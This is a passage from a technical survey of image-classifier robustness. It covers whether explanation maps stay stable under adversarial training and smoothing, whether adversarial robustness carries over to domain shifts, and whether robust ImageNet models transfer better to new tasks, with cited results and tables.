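In CIFAR-10 networks trained with TRADES, increasing the weight on the stability term from 0 to 10 raised robust accuracy from 0% to 34.9% and nearly doubled the distance that remained between the explanation maps after the attack. But the maps were also farther apart before the attack at the higher weight, and the attack closed about the same share of the distance, 40% at a weight of 0 and 38% at a weight of 10.

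Chen and colleagues then added a term to adversarial training that either penalised or rewarded changes in a map caused by random noise in the image. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with distances in units of 10⁻⁷. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Network and training | Robust accuracy | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
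| Small network, ordinary | 0.0% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40% |
| Small network, adversarial | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 59% |
| Small network, map changes penalised | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64% |
| Small network, map changes rewarded | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 60% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 0.0% | 14.0 | 6.1 | 56% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0 | 21.9 | 32% |
| ResNet-18, map changes penalised | 29.7% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
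| ResNet-18, map changes rewarded | 29.3% | 70.2 | 36.3 | 48% |

The three adversarially trained versions of each network have almost the same robust accuracy but very different distances. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust predictions and robust explanations aren't inherently linked.

However, penalising map changes lowered their measure of explanation robustness, because the maps of different images became more alike and the attacker started closer to the target. A network that gave every image the same map would score zero, although no attacker could change its maps. Measuring the share of the distance that the attack closed avoids this problem, but the results are also inconsistent, since adversarial training raised this share in the small network and lowered it in ResNet-18.

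The networks were also weak, reaching a clean accuracy of only about 65% after adversarial training. On a set of clothing images, the small network's accuracy was 74% under attack and 63% without one. An effective attack can't raise accuracy, because it could leave the images unchanged. The experiments are therefore better evidence that robust accuracy doesn't determine how explanations behave than they are about which training makes explanations stable.

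### A guarantee for explanations that remove features

Methods such as SHAP remove features and record how the output changes, so they don't depend on the slope at a single point. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved that these explanations inherit a stability bound from the model. Suppose the output can't change by more than L per unit of distance anywhere. If the input moves a distance r, the list of Shapley values for its d features moves by at most

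2 × √d × L × r.

Each Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs, one with the feature and one without it. Each output changes by at most L × r, so each difference, and therefore the average, changes by at most 2 × L × r. Combining the changes for all d features into a Euclidean length multiplies this bound by √d. With nine features, L = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the explanation can change by at most 0.3.

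Unlike a similar guarantee for gradients, this bound doesn't have to limit the model's curvature. In the rippled function, a move that reverses the slope hardly changes the effect of replacing x with a baseline of 0.

The formula assumes that the values filled in for removed features don't depend on the remaining ones. This holds if the explainer uses a fixed baseline or draws values at random from the whole dataset. Some explainers instead draw values that fit the remaining features. If two features are nearly copies of each other, a small change in one shifts the values filled in for the other. For these explainers, L + 2BM replaces L in the formula. B is the largest possible size of the output, which is 1 for a probability, and M limits how fast the distribution of filled-in values can change.

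M is zero for independent features. For two standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.99, M is about 5, which turns an L of 0.5 into 10.5. Some datasets have no usable limit. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) gives related guarantees that hold with a certain probability, based on how likely the model is to be smooth around an input.

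Adversarial training doesn't necessarily produce the small L that Lin and colleagues need. It controls the model near the training images, but a photo with half its pixels replaced by grey may be far from all of them. The bounds are also conservative, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, because they use a single L for the whole input space. Random sampling inside the explainer can add instability too. The theorem is therefore compatible with the unstable LIME and SHAP explanations that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found for a neural network.

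Lin and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of weight decay, which penalises large weights and so tends to lower L. Networks trained with more weight decay had more stable Shapley values. On a dataset of wine measurements, this was true for all three ways of filling in removed features.

### Changing the model or only its description

Adversarial training, weight decay and training aimed directly at explanations all change the model, so they can change its predictions as well as its explanations. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), which Chen and colleagues cite, takes the last approach, adding a term to the training loss to make attributions more robust.

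SmoothGrad changes the explanation without changing the model. It adds random noise to copies of the input, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the results. For the rippled function, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 is enough to keep the average slope within 0.001 of 1 everywhere. This average is also the exact gradient of a different model that averages the original model's scores over the same noise. A developer who uses SmoothGrad but keeps the original model is therefore explaining a slightly different model from the one in use.

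A few extreme values can distort an average, so *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) proposes a median test that sorts each feature's scores across the noisy copies, drops the extremes and averages the rest. If a pixel scores 0.1 on nine copies and 0.9 on the tenth, the ordinary average is 0.18, but the trimmed average is 0.1. The test can also mark which features are significantly important or unimportant and leave the others undecided.

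Gan and colleagues applied the median test to RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image and records how the output changes. With ten noisy copies per image, the typical standard deviation of a score fell from 0.116 to about 0.050. Part of this improvement probably comes from running RISE ten times instead of once, since its random masks make the result vary between runs even on the same image. The test only slightly affected faithfulness for the original image.

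### What the stability measures compare

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in an explanation by the change in the input, a ratio called a local Lipschitz estimate. This ratio can grow without limit in a ReLU network because the gradient jumps. If it jumps by 2 between points 0.001 apart, the ratio is 2,000, and closer points give even larger ratios. Yeh and colleagues avoid the division by using max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a fixed radius. Max-sensitivity would be 2 in this example.

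Neither measure accounts for whether the model behaves differently at the two inputs. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change if the model reaches the same answer in a different way. Their relative stability measures divide the percentage change in the explanation by the percentage change in the input, the percentage change in the model's internal representation, or the change in its output scores. If the explanation changes by 50%, the input by 1% and the representation by 40%, the ratio is 50 for the input but only 1.25 for the representation. In this case, the large change in the explanation reflects a large change inside the model.

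In a comparison of seven explanation methods, including a random control, on three tabular datasets, none was completely stable, but SmoothGrad did best on the measures based on representations and outputs. However, percentages can exaggerate changes in unimportant features, since an attribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.01 has grown by 900%.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) address a different question with soft stability, which they introduce in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They compute the explanation once, for a fixed input. They then blank out everything except the highest-scoring quarter of the features, add some of the others back at random, and check whether the prediction stays the same. The stability rate is the share of additions that leave it unchanged. In one example, LIME selected parts of a photo that a model classified as a loggerhead sea turtle.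 Adding three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

About 150 random additions are enough to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence, for any model. LIME and SHAP had the highest rates on image models, but the differences between methods were less clear on a language model. Jin and colleagues could often raise the rate by averaging the model's predictions over copies of the input with randomly blanked features, but this changes the model.

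A high rate shows that adding features rarely changes the answer based on the selected ones, but not that the explanation would stay the same if the input changed slightly. That answer may also differ from the model's prediction for the full input, because the definition compares only partly blank inputs.

### A constant explanation is perfectly stable

An explanation that gives every input the same map is perfectly stable but useless. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own max-sensitivity measure, and their answer is to judge stability together with faithfulness. They measure unfaithfulness, or infidelity, as the average over many input changes of

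(change in output predicted by the explanation − actual change in output)².

The predicted change in output is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its attribution. For the rippled function, the output differs by 0.109 between x = 0 and x = −0.1. The gradient at 0 is 3, which predicts a difference of 0.3 and gives a squared error of about 0.036. A constant explanation of 0 has a smaller error of 0.012. SmoothGrad's slope of about 1 predicts 0.1, with an error of less than 0.0001, so the smoothed explanation is both stable and faithful here.

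The ordinary gradient is more faithful for a much smaller change. Between x = 0 and x = −0.001, the output differs by 0.00299. The gradient predicts 0.003, while SmoothGrad predicts 0.001. So whether smoothing makes an explanation more or less faithful depends on the size of the changes the explanation is supposed to describe.

In Yeh and colleagues' tests on MNIST, SmoothGrad reduced the max-sensitivity of gradient explanations from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The gains were smaller on colour images. For one type of gradient explanation on CIFAR-10, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94, but sensitivity stayed at 1.15. Yeh and colleagues proved that smoothing can reduce infidelity when the explanation varies much more than the model's output, but too much smoothing pushes the explanation towards a constant.

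Yeh and colleagues also showed 16 participants pictures of birds and frogs with captions, together with an explanation of a model's prediction, and asked whether the model relied on the picture or the caption. Participants were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 50% with SmoothGrad, which is no better than guessing. With the explanation that minimised infidelity, they were right 88% of the time. The researchers had designed that explanation around the two halves of the image, which gave it an advantage in this task, but the result still shows that more stable maps aren't necessarily more informative.

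Stability can conflict with faithfulness when a model changes its reasoning abruptly. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that sends an input down one branch if a feature is 2.99 and another if it is 3.01. The two branches may use entirely different features, so a faithful explanation has to change between them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones. That may be true when several explanations fit the same behaviour, but the decision tree shows that the most stable explanation isn't always faithful.

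### Does an unstable explanation reveal a fragile prediction?

*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) argues that a prediction with an unstable explanation may be open to attack from several directions. Training against one adversarial example would then leave other effective ones. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models that resisted attacks on their explanations tended to resist attacks on their predictions too.

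Neither kind of stability implies the other, though. The rippled function's explanation reverses under input changes far too small to change its prediction. A linear classifier's gradient explanation does not change with the input, but an attacker may still be able to flip its prediction with tiny changes.

The results for whole networks don't show that unstable explanations are a reliable warning of fragile predictions either. In the small CIFAR-10 network, the extra training term changed the remaining distance between maps from 1.3 to 7.6, but robust accuracy stayed at about 35%. A more useful test would compare inputs within one network to see whether those with the least stable explanations are also the easiest to attack. Even if they are, a developer can find fragile predictions by attacking the predictions directly.

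## Does robustness to small changes help when the data come from a new domain?

Robustness to small changes guarantees good results in a new domain only if that domain differs from the old one by equally small changes. Most real domain shifts are much larger. In experiments, robust image classifiers did better than expected on some large shifts, such as from photographs to paintings and sculptures, but gained nothing or lost accuracy on many others.

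### An attack as a change of domain

Adversarial training already prepares a model for one kind of domain shift. Suppose an attacker moves every input in a dataset by at most epsilon and leaves the labels alone. The moved inputs form a new distribution, which we can treat as a target domain. Training against the worst perturbation of each input is the same as training against the worst domain that the attacker could create this way:

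average of (largest loss within epsilon of each input) = largest average loss in any domain reachable by moving each input at most epsilon.

Suppose a dataset has two images, and within the budget the attacker can raise the loss to at most 2.0 on the first and 0.6 on the second. The left side is the average, 1.3. No reachable domain can have a higher average loss, because neither image's loss can exceed its maximum. The attacker can reach exactly 1.3, because moving one image to its worst position doesn't restrict the other. The same argument works for any number of inputs.

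Adversarial training is therefore a special case of distributionally robust optimisation. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) describes such optimisation as minimising the worst-case loss over all distributions close to that of the data. In adversarial training, "close" means that no input has moved further than epsilon. A looser definition limits only the average distance. With an average limit of 0.1, an attacker could move one image in ten by a distance of 1 and leave the rest alone, so a model has to cope with a wider range of domains.

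An attacker can also add the same perturbation to every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied these universal perturbations in 2017. A universal perturbation is like any other when applied to a single image, but applying it to the whole dataset creates a domain shift, because it moves the entire distribution by the same amount in the same direction.

Adding the same perturbation to every image makes it easier to detect than using a separate one for each image. Suppose the perturbation changes every pixel value by 8/255, or about 0.031. The average of 10,000 altered images then differs from the usual average by that same perturbation. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, chance variation in the average is only about 0.0025, so the perturbation stands out and a developer could subtract it.

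In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested something close to a universal perturbation. They added either a regular wave pattern or its negative, chosen at random, to each ImageNet photo. Some patterns with a Euclidean length of 24 reduced accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognize what the photos showed.

### Shifts larger than the budget

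A sketch of a dog differs from a photograph of one by much more than a small change. Where the photograph shows grey fur with a brightness of 0.4, the sketch may show white paper with a brightness of 1. That difference of 0.6 is 153 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, while the common limit for a small change is eight steps per pixel.

Allowing larger pixel changes doesn't solve the problem. If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.5, they can turn every image the same grey, because every value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. A classifier has to give all these grey images the same answer, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common class. The photograph and the sketch share the dog's shape, but a limit on pixel changes doesn't capture this similarity.

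Perturbing inputs also cannot produce some domain shifts. At the first hospital, 10% of the scanned patients may have pneumonia, compared with 30% at the second. A perturbed scan keeps its label, so the share of patients with pneumonia stays at 10% whatever the attacker does.

### A bound on the error in the new domain

In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that applies to shifts of any size. Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, state it for classifiers with two classes:

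target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + best joint error.

The source error is the share of source inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

The divergence depends on the set of classifiers the developer is choosing from, such as all networks of a certain design. Any two classifiers in the set disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two shares across all pairs in the set.

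The best joint error is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any one classifier in the set can achieve. It is large if similar inputs have different labels in the two domains, since no single classifier can then do well in both.

Suppose the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10%, and the best joint error is 4%, made up of 1% in the source domain and 3% in the target domain. The target error is then at most 5% + 10% + 4% = 19%. The proof compares the developer's classifier with the one that has the best joint error:

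1. On source inputs, the first is wrong 5% of the time and the second 1%, so they disagree on at most 6%.
2. Their disagreement can be at most 10 percentage points higher in the target domain, so they disagree on at most 16% of target inputs.
3. The developer's classifier can be wrong on a target input only if it disagrees with the other one or if the other one is wrong. This happens on at most 16% + 3% = 19% of target inputs.

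The bound is often loose because each step in its derivation uses the worst case. The divergence depends on the pair of classifiers whose rate of disagreement changes most between the two domains, even if the developer would never use either of them. A flexible set of networks may include two that agree on every photograph and disagree on every sketch. The bound is then useless because half the divergence is 100%. Nobody can calculate the best joint error without labels from the target domain, and Wang and colleagues note that researchers usually just assume it is small.

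Measurements by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an idea of how large the divergence can be. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and also tested them on ObjectNet, a set of photos that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. On the 113 classes that the two test sets share, an average pair of networks disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet photos and 50.9% of the ObjectNet photos. For any set that includes these networks, half the divergence is therefore at least 26%, even without a search for the worst pair. (The argument for two classes also works for more.)

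Robustness doesn't appear in the bound, but it can limit the divergence when the shift is small. Suppose the target domain comes from moving each source input by at most epsilon, and no classifier in the set changes its prediction on more than 3% of inputs as a result. Any two classifiers can then switch between agreeing and disagreeing on at most 6% of inputs, so half the divergence is at most 6%. This limit doesn't hold for larger shifts, so only experiments can show whether robustness helps there.

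### Separating robustness from accuracy

A model that does well in a new domain may simply be better overall. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 75% in a new domain and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate in both domains but loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

They therefore measure effective robustness, a model's accuracy in the new domain minus the accuracy that ordinary models with the same original accuracy typically get there. If ordinary models with an accuracy of 80% typically drop to 70%, a model that drops from 80% to only 75% has an effective robustness of 5 points. They estimate the typical values from 78 ImageNet models trained without special attention to robustness.

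They tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as corruptions and attacks, and others were natural, meaning the test images were unmodified but came from a different source. One natural test set, ImageNetV2, was built by repeating the procedure that produced the original ImageNet test images. Ordinary models still lost accuracy on it, but their original accuracy predicted their new accuracy almost perfectly.

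Robustness to synthetic changes predicted very little about robustness on new datasets. Among models trained with a robustness method or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Both kinds of robustness were averaged over many corruptions or attacks, and some individual ones were better predictors. For instance, accuracy on blurred images was more closely related to accuracy on new datasets, but training on blurred images didn't give models much effective robustness on those datasets.

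The choice of synthetic tests may also matter. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites a 2021 study by Laugros and colleagues in which the link between synthetic and natural robustness was much stronger when the tests covered a broad range of perturbations.

In the comparison by Taori and colleagues, the only approach that helped on several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied datasets. Even then, the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell only from 8.6 to 7.5 points at best, and one network trained on 300 million images had no effective robustness. Variety may matter more than quantity. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites evidence that CLIP, a model that matches images to text, owes its robustness mainly to the diversity of its training data.

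These models date from 2020 or earlier, but more recent work also finds that accuracy explains much of what looks like robustness. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger versions of an image classifier called DeiT3 lost less accuracy under a range of shifts because they were more accurate to begin with. When the analysis corrected for original accuracy, model size correlated negatively (−0.36) with accuracy on the shifted images, so extra parameters didn't help by themselves.

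### Video frames and paintings

Adversarial training did help with some natural shifts. Taori and colleagues took groups of neighbouring video frames that look alike to a person and looked for the frame in each group that a model was most likely to get wrong. This resembles searching for the worst perturbation, except that the changes come from the video itself. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness on two sets of videos.

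However, this was mostly not enough to make up for their lower clean accuracy. On the worst frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version on one set of videos and 0.7 points less on the other.

The results were more favourable on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained network, which also had a component to remove noise from its internal features, scored 22.7 points above the level expected from its accuracy on photographs. It was 5.7 points more accurate on the renditions than the same network without either measure.

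A painting differs from a photograph by far more than any budget used in training, so the worst-case guarantee can't explain this gain. A possible reason is that paintings lack many of the non-robust features found in photographs, so a network that relies less on those features after adversarial training may lose less accuracy. But the result comes from one network with two changes, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training contributed.

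### Gains on noise and losses on fog

The same mechanism can make a network less accurate in other conditions. Ford and colleagues had found that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise made networks less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast. Yin and colleagues set out to explain why. They analyzed images as sums of waves, in which low-frequency waves produce gradual changes in brightness and high-frequency waves produce fine detail.

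Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it is much stronger relative to the image at the high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies. Yin and colleagues suggested that both kinds of training teach a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones, which improves accuracy on noisy images but reduces it on foggy ones.

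The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10. Each corruption figure is an average over five levels of severity, and the last column covers all the corruptions they tested.

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Pixelation | Fog | Contrast | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 68% | 73% | 90% | 82% | 77% |
| Gaussian noise | 94% | 92% | 90% | 72% | 57% | 83% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 83% | 85% | 73% | 77% | 81% |
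| AutoAugment | 97% | 78% | 71% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the measure. It raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 77% to 81%, but it also raised the mean corruption error by 8%. The mean corruption error is measured relative to the ordinary network's errors, so a loss on fog counts heavily because that network makes few errors there.

Several other experiments support the frequency explanation. When Yin and colleagues added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the two networks trained on perturbed images. With high-frequency noise, it made more errors than they did. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on images with the high frequencies filtered out. Its accuracy rose from 85% to 91% on out-of-focus images, but fell from 90% to 82% in fog and from 82% to 69%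 under contrast changes.

But frequency doesn't explain everything. Training on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog lowered accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74% to 46%, when it should have helped if frequency were all that mattered. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, because photographs contain so little of them, but can't do the same with low ones.

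AutoAugment avoided most of these losses by training the network on a varied mixture of image transformations. Its developers had chosen the mixture to improve clean accuracy, and Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. Variety in training seems more useful than strong protection against one type of perturbation, although some wave patterns still reduced this network's accuracy more than the ordinary network's.

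### When original accuracy predicts accuracy in a new domain

Ordinary accuracy is often a good guide to results in a new domain, even if robustness to perturbations is a poor one. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They converted each accuracy into a normal quantile and fitted a straight line relating the results in the two domains. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the fit was 0.997 for a remake of the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved its results along the line rather than away from it.

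The Ben-David bound doesn't predict this pattern. It limits how much higher the target error can be than the source error, but allows any result within that limit. The models Miller and colleagues tested lost substantial accuracy, but by a predictable amount.

They show how this can happen with a simple model of the data. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in many dimensions. In the new domain, the distance between the clouds' centres is α times as large, their spread is γ times as large, and the centres also shift a little in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained on the original data,

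z(target accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × z(source accuracy),

where z is the normal quantile. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy has a quantile of 2.0 in the source domain and 1.4 in the target domain, which corresponds to 91.9%. One with 84.1% accuracy drops to 75.8%.

The random shift hardly matters, for the same reason that random noise rarely flips a prediction. But the formula can fail if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore do equally well in a new domain even if one is far easier to attack. This fits the near-zero correlation that Taori and colleagues found for attacks.

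The formula also fails if the new domain changes the shape of the clouds. CIFAR-10 images vary more in some directions than in others, while Gaussian noise adds the same variation in every direction. On images with this noise, the fit dropped to 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, the fit rose to 0.93.

Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images, is very like the example of the two hospitals. Its images come from several hospitals, which stain and photograph samples differently. Accuracy at the hospitals used for training was a poor guide to accuracy at a new one. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals scored between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% at the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

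Higher accuracy in the source domain can even go with lower accuracy in the target domain. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, find that noisy training data and irrelevant features can together be enough to reverse the usual positive relationship. A model may fit wrong labels by using features unrelated to the task, and a shift in those features then causes new errors.

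### Equally accurate models that fail differently

Even models trained in the same way can perform differently in a new domain. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks, which had an average ImageNet accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, their average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images didn't reliably indicate how well it would do on corrupted ones.

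D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for cases where the training data and the usual test don't determine which of many equally accurate models the developer gets. One network may happen to rely on fine detail and another on outlines, and the difference shows up only in a new domain that lacks the detail.

This is compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. Their models differed widely in accuracy, so small deviations from the line barely affected the fit. Among models with nearly the same accuracy on the original data, those deviations account for nearly all the differences in accuracy under the shift. The deviations were also much smaller for a natural shift than for pixelation. On ObjectNet, the accuracy of the 50 networks had a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

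The problem also affected medical models. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, starting each from a different random initialisation. The models' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera had supplied only 287 images, so some extra variation was expected, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample didn't explain all of it. A hospital choosing between equally accurate models therefore needs to test them on images from its own cameras.

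### Does robust accuracy carry over?

A model may also face attacks in the new domain. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 models, most of them adversarially trained, on both original and shifted images. The shifted images included the usual corruptions and photos from other datasets with the same classes. On the shifted images, robust accuracy was on average 18 points lower for CIFAR-10 models with an attack budget of 8/255, and 27 points lower for ImageNet models with a budget of 4/255.

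The table gives results for four CIFAR-10 models. BDM had the highest robust accuracy on the original images, and CARD-Deck was first on RobustBench's leaderboard for corruptions.

| Model | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, shifted | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
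| Standard adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

CARD-Deck had the highest accuracy of the four on shifted images, though corruptions account for half of that accuracy score and the method was designed to handle them. It had almost no resistance to attacks, so a model can handle many domain shifts well and still be highly vulnerable to attack.

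Among adversarially trained models, robust accuracy on the original images usually predicted robust accuracy on shifted images well. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) had already studied how robust models perform under distribution shifts, but Li and colleagues consider its evidence too narrow because it covered only three shifts and 39 models of similar design. In their larger comparison, a linear relationship between the two accuracies explained over 90% of the variation for most shifts. Noise, fog and contrast changes were among the exceptions. One method lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

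Li and colleagues also found that the most robust models lost the most points, and they conclude that progress on the original data brings diminishing returns on other data. BDM lost more points than TRADES (26 against 21) but kept a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy (63% against 60%).

The gains are very small for some shifts. In fog, an ImageNet model gains only about 1 point of robust accuracy for every 10 points gained on clear images. Li and colleagues extended their trend lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robust accuracy on the original data, and estimated that it would reach only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. These estimates are rough because no existing model comes close to perfect robust accuracy, and the trend may not continue that far.

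Extra training data and newer network designs improved robust accuracy on shifted images, and some of the gain exceeded what the trend predicted. Combining adversarial training with a method for new domains was less successful. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained against several kinds of attack, with each kind treated as a separate domain so that the network would learn features that work in all of them. Its robust accuracy on shifted images was 26.2%, compared with 30.2% for standard adversarial training. They suggest that using different groups of images as the domains might work better.

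## Do robust models make better starting points for new tasks?

An adversarially trained network can be a better starting point for a new task than an ordinary one, even though it is less accurate on its original task. The benefit is largest when the new images have low resolution or when few of them have labels. On sharper photographs it is usually small, and training with a large perturbation budget often lowers accuracy on the new task. Accuracy here is measured on unperturbed images, so it doesn't show whether the new model also resists attacks.

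An image classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer computes the class scores from them. To reuse such a network for a new task, developers usually either freeze the earlier weights and train only a new final layer, or add a new final layer and fine-tune every weight. Training only the final layer takes little computation and shows directly how useful the existing features are, but fine-tuning every weight usually gives higher accuracy.

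### Twelve target datasets

Kornblith, Shlens and Le found in 2019 that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to do better on new tasks. Adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy, so one might expect it to hurt performance on new tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). They trained four network designs normally and also adversarially, using nine limits on the size of the input change, from 0.01 to 5 in Euclidean length. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy was 75.8% after normal training, 62.8% with a limit of 3 and 56.1% with a limit of 5.

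They then reused the networks on 12 datasets, which had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. Two were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Eight others each covered one subject: aircraft, birds, cars, flowers, food, pets, textures or scenes. The last two contained everyday objects.

With frozen features, the best robust network beat the best ordinary one on 11 of the 12 datasets. Its lead was 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, but at most 6 on any other dataset. When Salman and colleagues fine-tuned every weight, the robust networks led on 10 datasets. The average gain was only 0.8 points, and the largest was 3.1, on CIFAR-100.

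This comparison favours the robust networks because it compares the best of 36 with the best of four. Some of the smallest gains could be due to chance. Much of the result also comes from one network design. Outside the two CIFAR datasets, all ten of the best robust results with frozen features came from the widest network, with a budget of 0.25 or less.

In that network, a budget of 0.01 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 79.8% to 89.9%. The same budget changed the other three designs' accuracy by less than 3 points. Salman and colleagues conclude that robust networks benefit more from extra width than ordinary ones. But a perturbation of length 0.01, spread evenly over an ImageNet photo, changes each value by less than a hundredth of a brightness step. Resistance to changes this small can hardly explain a ten-point gain, so the ordinary version of this network may have been an unusually poor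 starting point.

### Image resolution and the best budget

The best budget varied a lot between datasets. For ResNet-50 with frozen features, it was 3 for both CIFAR datasets, 1 for aircraft and for the smaller collection of objects, and 0.5 for cars. On the other seven datasets, the best robust version had a budget of 0.1 or less and gained at most about 2 points. For flowers, the ordinary network was slightly better than any robust one.

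Salman and colleagues suggest that training with large budgets removes fine detail from a network's features. If a single pixel determines an image's class, and its value differs between classes by less than the budget, a robust network has learned to ignore that difference, so its features may no longer contain it.

Low-resolution images avoid this problem because developers enlarge them to fit the network. If an image becomes seven times as wide and high, each pixel becomes 49 pixels. A difference with a Euclidean length of 0.5 then grows to 0.5 × √49 = 3.5, which exceeds a budget of 3.

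To test this, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to CIFAR-10's resolution of 32 × 32 pixels and then enlarged them again. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50 with frozen features.

| Dataset | Ordinary, original images | Budget 3, original images | Ordinary, shrunk images | Budget 3, shrunk images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 94.8% | 79.6% | 94.8% |
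| Aircraft | 37.3% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 28.6% |
| Birds | 48.4% | 37.1% | 13.9% | 23.0% |
| Pets | 90.9% | 82.5% | 54.0% | 69.4% |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 82.2% | 75.4% | 42.7% | 59.8% |
| Textures | 68.1% | 59.6% | 41.3% | 43.8% |

The network with a budget of 3 did better than the ordinary network on only three of the 12 datasets with the original images, but on all 12 with the shrunk images. Shrinking the images lowered both networks' accuracy, but lowered the ordinary network's more.

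This result also fits the finding by Yin and colleagues that adversarially trained networks rely less on fine detail. That helps when images are too coarse to show such detail, but hurts when the task requires it, as in identifying bird species by their markings.

Source accuracy still matters for robust networks. Salman and colleagues trained six other designs with a budget of 3 and fine-tuned every weight on CIFAR-10. ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in the results. They conclude that accuracy and robustness have separate effects, and that at a fixed level of robustness, a more accurate network is a better starting point.

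### Small datasets and faster learning

Robust pretraining helps most when the new task has few labelled images. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, varied the number of images from 100 to the full dataset. They trained a new final layer and the last few blocks of a ResNet-50 and froze the rest, which is between the two usual procedures. The table compares an ordinary network with one adversarially trained with a budget of 3, with three blocks trained on the new task in both cases.

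| Labelled images | House numbers, ordinary | House numbers, robust | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.5% | 37.9% | 48.5% | 51.9% |
| 400 | 37.3% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 71.7% |
| 1,600 | 62.1% | 77.8% | 79.7% | 83.8% |
| 25,600 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
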